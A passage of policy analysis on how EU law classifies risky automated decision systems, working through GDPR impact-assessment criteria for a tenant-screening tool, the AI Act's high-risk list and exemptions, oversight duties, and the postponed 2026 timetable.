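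Sometimes one criterion is enough to justify an assessment. A doctor practising alone meets two, because she holds sensitive data about vulnerable patients, but the guidelines do not call for an assessment in her case. They do call for one from a hospital, which holds such data on a large scale. An organisation that meets the criteria but considers the risk low must record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer.

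### Counting the criteria for a tenant-screening tool

Suppose a letting agency screens 30,000 applicants a year for flats across a country. Its software combines their bank statements with a credit agency's records and reports from previous landlords, and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The agency automatically refuses anyone who scores below 40.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
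| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | The software scores each applicant |
| Automated decision with a significant effect | Yes | A low score means no flat |
| Systematic monitoring | No | The agency does not observe people over time |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | Bank statements show private spending |
| Large scale | Probably | 30,000 people a year, nationwide |
| Matching or combining datasets | Yes | Tenants would not expect old landlords' reports to be used this way |
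| Vulnerable people | Probably | Applicants have much less power than the agency |
| Innovative technology | No | The model is of a long-established type |
| Preventing people from using a service or contract | Yes | The agency refuses the tenancy |

The tool clearly meets five criteria and probably meets seven, so the agency should do an assessment. But three of the seven (scoring, automated decisions and refusing a contract) nearly always occur together when software rejects people, so the count overstates the number of separate problems.

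The count also ignores how strongly a system meets each criterion. A landlord with three flats who scores applicants in a spreadsheet and rejects the lowest meets at least two criteria as well. The count would be too crude for determining whether a tool is legal, but it only determines whether someone has to examine the tool, so a low threshold is reasonable. The small landlord can record why she thinks the risk is low.

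The nine criteria do not include irreversibility, so a tool that could leave a family homeless scores no higher for that than one that refuses a phone contract. The organisation has to consider the severity of the harm later, in the assessment itself.

The letting agency must complete the assessment before using the software. It has to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and identify the risks and safeguards. Where appropriate, it must also ask applicants or their representatives for their views. They might point out that landlords' reports include disputes the tenant won, and the agency could then let people respond to a report before refusing them. If the remaining risk is high, the agency must consult the data protection authority. A company that fails to do a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is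 higher. The agency does not have to publish the assessment, so rejected applicants may never see it.

### How a use becomes high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act has two routes to the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. The first covers AI that is a product such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to check that product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III.

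Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include software that sorts CVs. Those under essential services include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

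Annex III does not name tenant screening. The closest entry is creditworthiness, which might apply if the letting agency's score predicts whether someone will pay the rent. That entry would be much harder to apply if the score predicted complaints from neighbours. If a city used the software to allocate social housing, the entry on public benefits and services would probably cover it. The same refusal could therefore come from a high-risk system or an unregulated one, depending on what the software predicts and who uses it.

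### The criteria for changing the list

The European Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation, but only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Article 7(2) lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The table groups the main ones and applies them to tenant screening.

| Group | What the Commission considers | Tenant screening |
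|---|---|---|
| Extent of use | How widely organisations use the system, how many people it could harm and how badly, and whether one group would suffer more | Potentially very wide, if many agencies buy the same software |
| Type of data | The nature and amount of data, especially special categories | Payments to a clinic or church can reveal health or religion |
| Dependence on the outcome | Whether people can realistically opt out | Hard to avoid if most landlords screen |
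| Imbalance of power | Differences in status, knowledge, wealth or age | Large where housing is scarce |
| Reversibility | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | The flat goes to another tenant |
| Available redress | Whether EU law already offers effective remedies or prevents the risk | Data protection and discrimination law cover part of it |

The Commission must also consider the system's purpose, its autonomy, whether a person can override it, any harm it has already caused, and its likely benefits.

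Article 7(2) of the AI Act is stricter about irreversibility than Canada's form, where the worst answer adds only a few points. An outcome that damages someone's health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. When the Commission considers what redress people have, it must also disregard claims for damages. That exclusion suits the Medicare cases, where money could not replace missed care.

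The criteria have no points or threshold, and the Commission uses them to change the list, not to classify individual systems. Neither the letting agency nor a rejected tenant can use them to change whether the agency's software counts as high-risk. The Commission has to judge whether tenant screening in general is as risky as, say, credit scoring. Someone refused by one agency can apply to another, which suggests a lower risk unless the agencies share a model, as many employers do.

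The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not reduce overall protection. It is supposed to review the list every year.

### The exemption for systems without significant risk

A use listed in Annex III is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of task. In recruitment, they might look like this:

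- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format
- improving work that a person has finished, such as correcting the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes
- detecting unusual patterns in past decisions, such as one recruiter becoming much stricter, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating applicants' certificates

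The last category could be very broad, because a vendor might describe any score as preparation for the recruiter's decision. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their work performance, health, finances or reliability.

The profiling rule probably exists because an evaluation can influence a decision even when a person formally makes it. A low reliability score gives a recruiter an opinion of an applicant, whereas a translated certificate only shows his qualifications. The British managers only glanced at candidates marked red, even though the rating was supposed to be advisory. Most software that scores people cannot use the exemption, though software that handles documents often can.

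The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, decides whether the exemption applies. Before putting the system on the market, it must record its reasoning and register the system. It must also show the reasoning to the authorities on request. The provider doesn't need approval in advance, but the authorities can later investigate and order it to comply. As with Canada's form, the organisation that gains most from a low classification makes the first judgement, but registration gives outsiders a chance to see who has claimed the exemption.

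### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 6 by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and the CJEU has the final say on what the law means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

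The draft classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which depends on how the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company's terms of service forbid customers to use its chatbot for hiring, but its advertisements show a manager ranking CVs with it, the ban would not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category. A general-purpose system can also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

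Customers can also take on a provider's legal duties. For example, this may happen if a provider has clearly ruled out using its chatbot for hiring and an employer adapts it to rank applicants anyway. This closes a loophole, but a small firm could take on those duties without realising it.

### Human oversight and its limits

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, as appropriate in the circumstances. Australia's fixed-rule tool decides home care funding without an override, and an AI system that did the same would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

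Laws rarely name automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act does, but a provider could try to meet that part of the duty with an on-screen warning. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") has further duties under Article 26. According to Ferrigno and colleagues, these include giving overseers the competence, training and authority they need, and suspending the system if necessary. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires the organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

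### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

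| Deployer | Listed use | Assessment required? |
|---|---|---|
| City | Deciding who gets welfare benefits | Yes |
| Private company running a public employment service | Ranking jobseekers for vacancies | Yes |
| Bank | Assessing creditworthiness | Yes |
| Health insurer | Setting a person's premium | Yes |
| Ordinary private employer | Sorting CVs | No |
| Public water company | AI safety component in the water supply | No |

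The European Commission's *Recital 96* includes housing among the public services that private organisations may provide. A non-profit landlord that allocates social housing might therefore need an assessment if its software falls under Annex III. An ordinary letting agency probably would not need one, unless its score counted as a credit assessment.

The exemption for private employers is a large gap, because hiring software can exclude the same people from many jobs. These employers will usually still need a data protection assessment, since scoring applicants and refusing them work meets several of the nine criteria. But that assessment may mainly cover how the employer handles data, with little on what happens to people the software keeps rejecting.

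A fundamental rights assessment must cover how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it could harm and in what ways, and how staff will oversee it. It must also explain what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A benefits agency would have to plan for late payments and wrongful refusals, though the article does not require it to keep paying people during an appeal.

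The 2026 amendments let organisations refer to their data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's AI Office will also provide a template questionnaire. Reusing text should reduce duplicated paperwork, but it also makes it easier to submit old text that doesn't cover the risk of someone losing a home or medical care.

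### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them as follows:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay occurred partly because technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The new dates will apply even if the other standards are late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

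If an employer starts using a hiring model before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives vendors a reason to present later updates as minor. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so a faulty benefits model could have more than three years before the rules apply to it.

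### What the list misses and what it catches unnecessarily

Annex III includes software that sets the price of health insurance, but not software that a private insurer uses to decide when to stop paying for nursing care, even though the second could do far more harm. A tool like nH Predict could therefore fall outside the Annex, although the entry on public benefits might apply if the insurer acted for a public authority.

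The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that systems outside the high-risk category can do serious harm. It gives the example of biased software that assesses applications for public permits or licences, which could effectively shut some groups out of public services. It lets organisations use sensitive data to check for such bias but does not require them to do so.

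Fixed-rule software like Robodebt's can also fall outside the AI Act, since the draft guidelines confirm that not every automated decision system counts as AI. The GDPR criteria apply to personal data whatever technique the software uses. Income averaging would have met several of them because it scored people's records, combined datasets from two agencies, and affected vulnerable people on a large scale.

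The list can also cover uses that do little harm. Suppose a café has eight applicants for a summer job and interviews them all. It uses software to rank them by likely reliability, but only to decide whom to phone first. The software profiles job applicants, so it does not qualify for the exemption, even though the ranking makes almost no difference. But the vendor cannot know that every customer will interview everyone, and another café might phone only the top two. Regulating the product by its intended purpose protects that café's applicants, though it somewhat burdens the first café.

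Legislators thought the old definition of "safety component" risked making the high-risk category too broad for AI in products. The Omnibus therefore excluded functions such as convenience and performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift would usually be excluded, unless its failure could open the doors between floors.

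### Lists or case-by-case assessment

Supporters of a list can argue that it lets a vendor know its obligations before building anything, and that the classification is the same for all the vendor's customers. The Commission says its guidelines should help authorities apply the law uniformly and enforce it effectively. A list is also harder to manipulate than a total score, because changing one answer on a form might lower a score but would not take hiring software off the list.

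Ferrigno and colleagues argue for examining how an organisation will use AI in particular situations. They suggest starting with a broad area, such as law enforcement, then examining each use within it separately, such as facial recognition, predictive policing or evaluating evidence. This could distinguish the café that interviews everyone from the one that phones only two people. But they concede that companies, especially smaller ones, may be unprepared to apply fundamental rights directly, because people can interpret those rights differently. Two vendors selling almost identical products could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the risk.

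Self-assessment also depends on providers being honest and competent. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and a list covers 160 of them. Self-assessment would identify more only if providers overlooked or understated the danger of fewer than 40. The exemption creates some of the same problem for the list, because providers could claim it wrongly. If they did so for 16 of the 160, only 144 would remain under the high-risk rules.

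A better design would keep the list as a minimum and add an open category for unlisted systems that could do serious and irreversible harm. The GDPR already works somewhat like this, since its duty to assess risky uses extends beyond its three examples. An open category would make the AI Act less predictable for some vendors, but it would cover insurers' coverage decisions without the Commission having to amend Annex III.

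Without such a category, the Commission has to find the missing uses through its annual review, and it may lack the evidence to do so. One of its criteria for adding a use is whether that use has already caused harm, but providers of unlisted systems do not have to register them or report serious incidents under the high-risk rules. The Commission will have to rely on complaints, journalists and researchers to learn about these systems.
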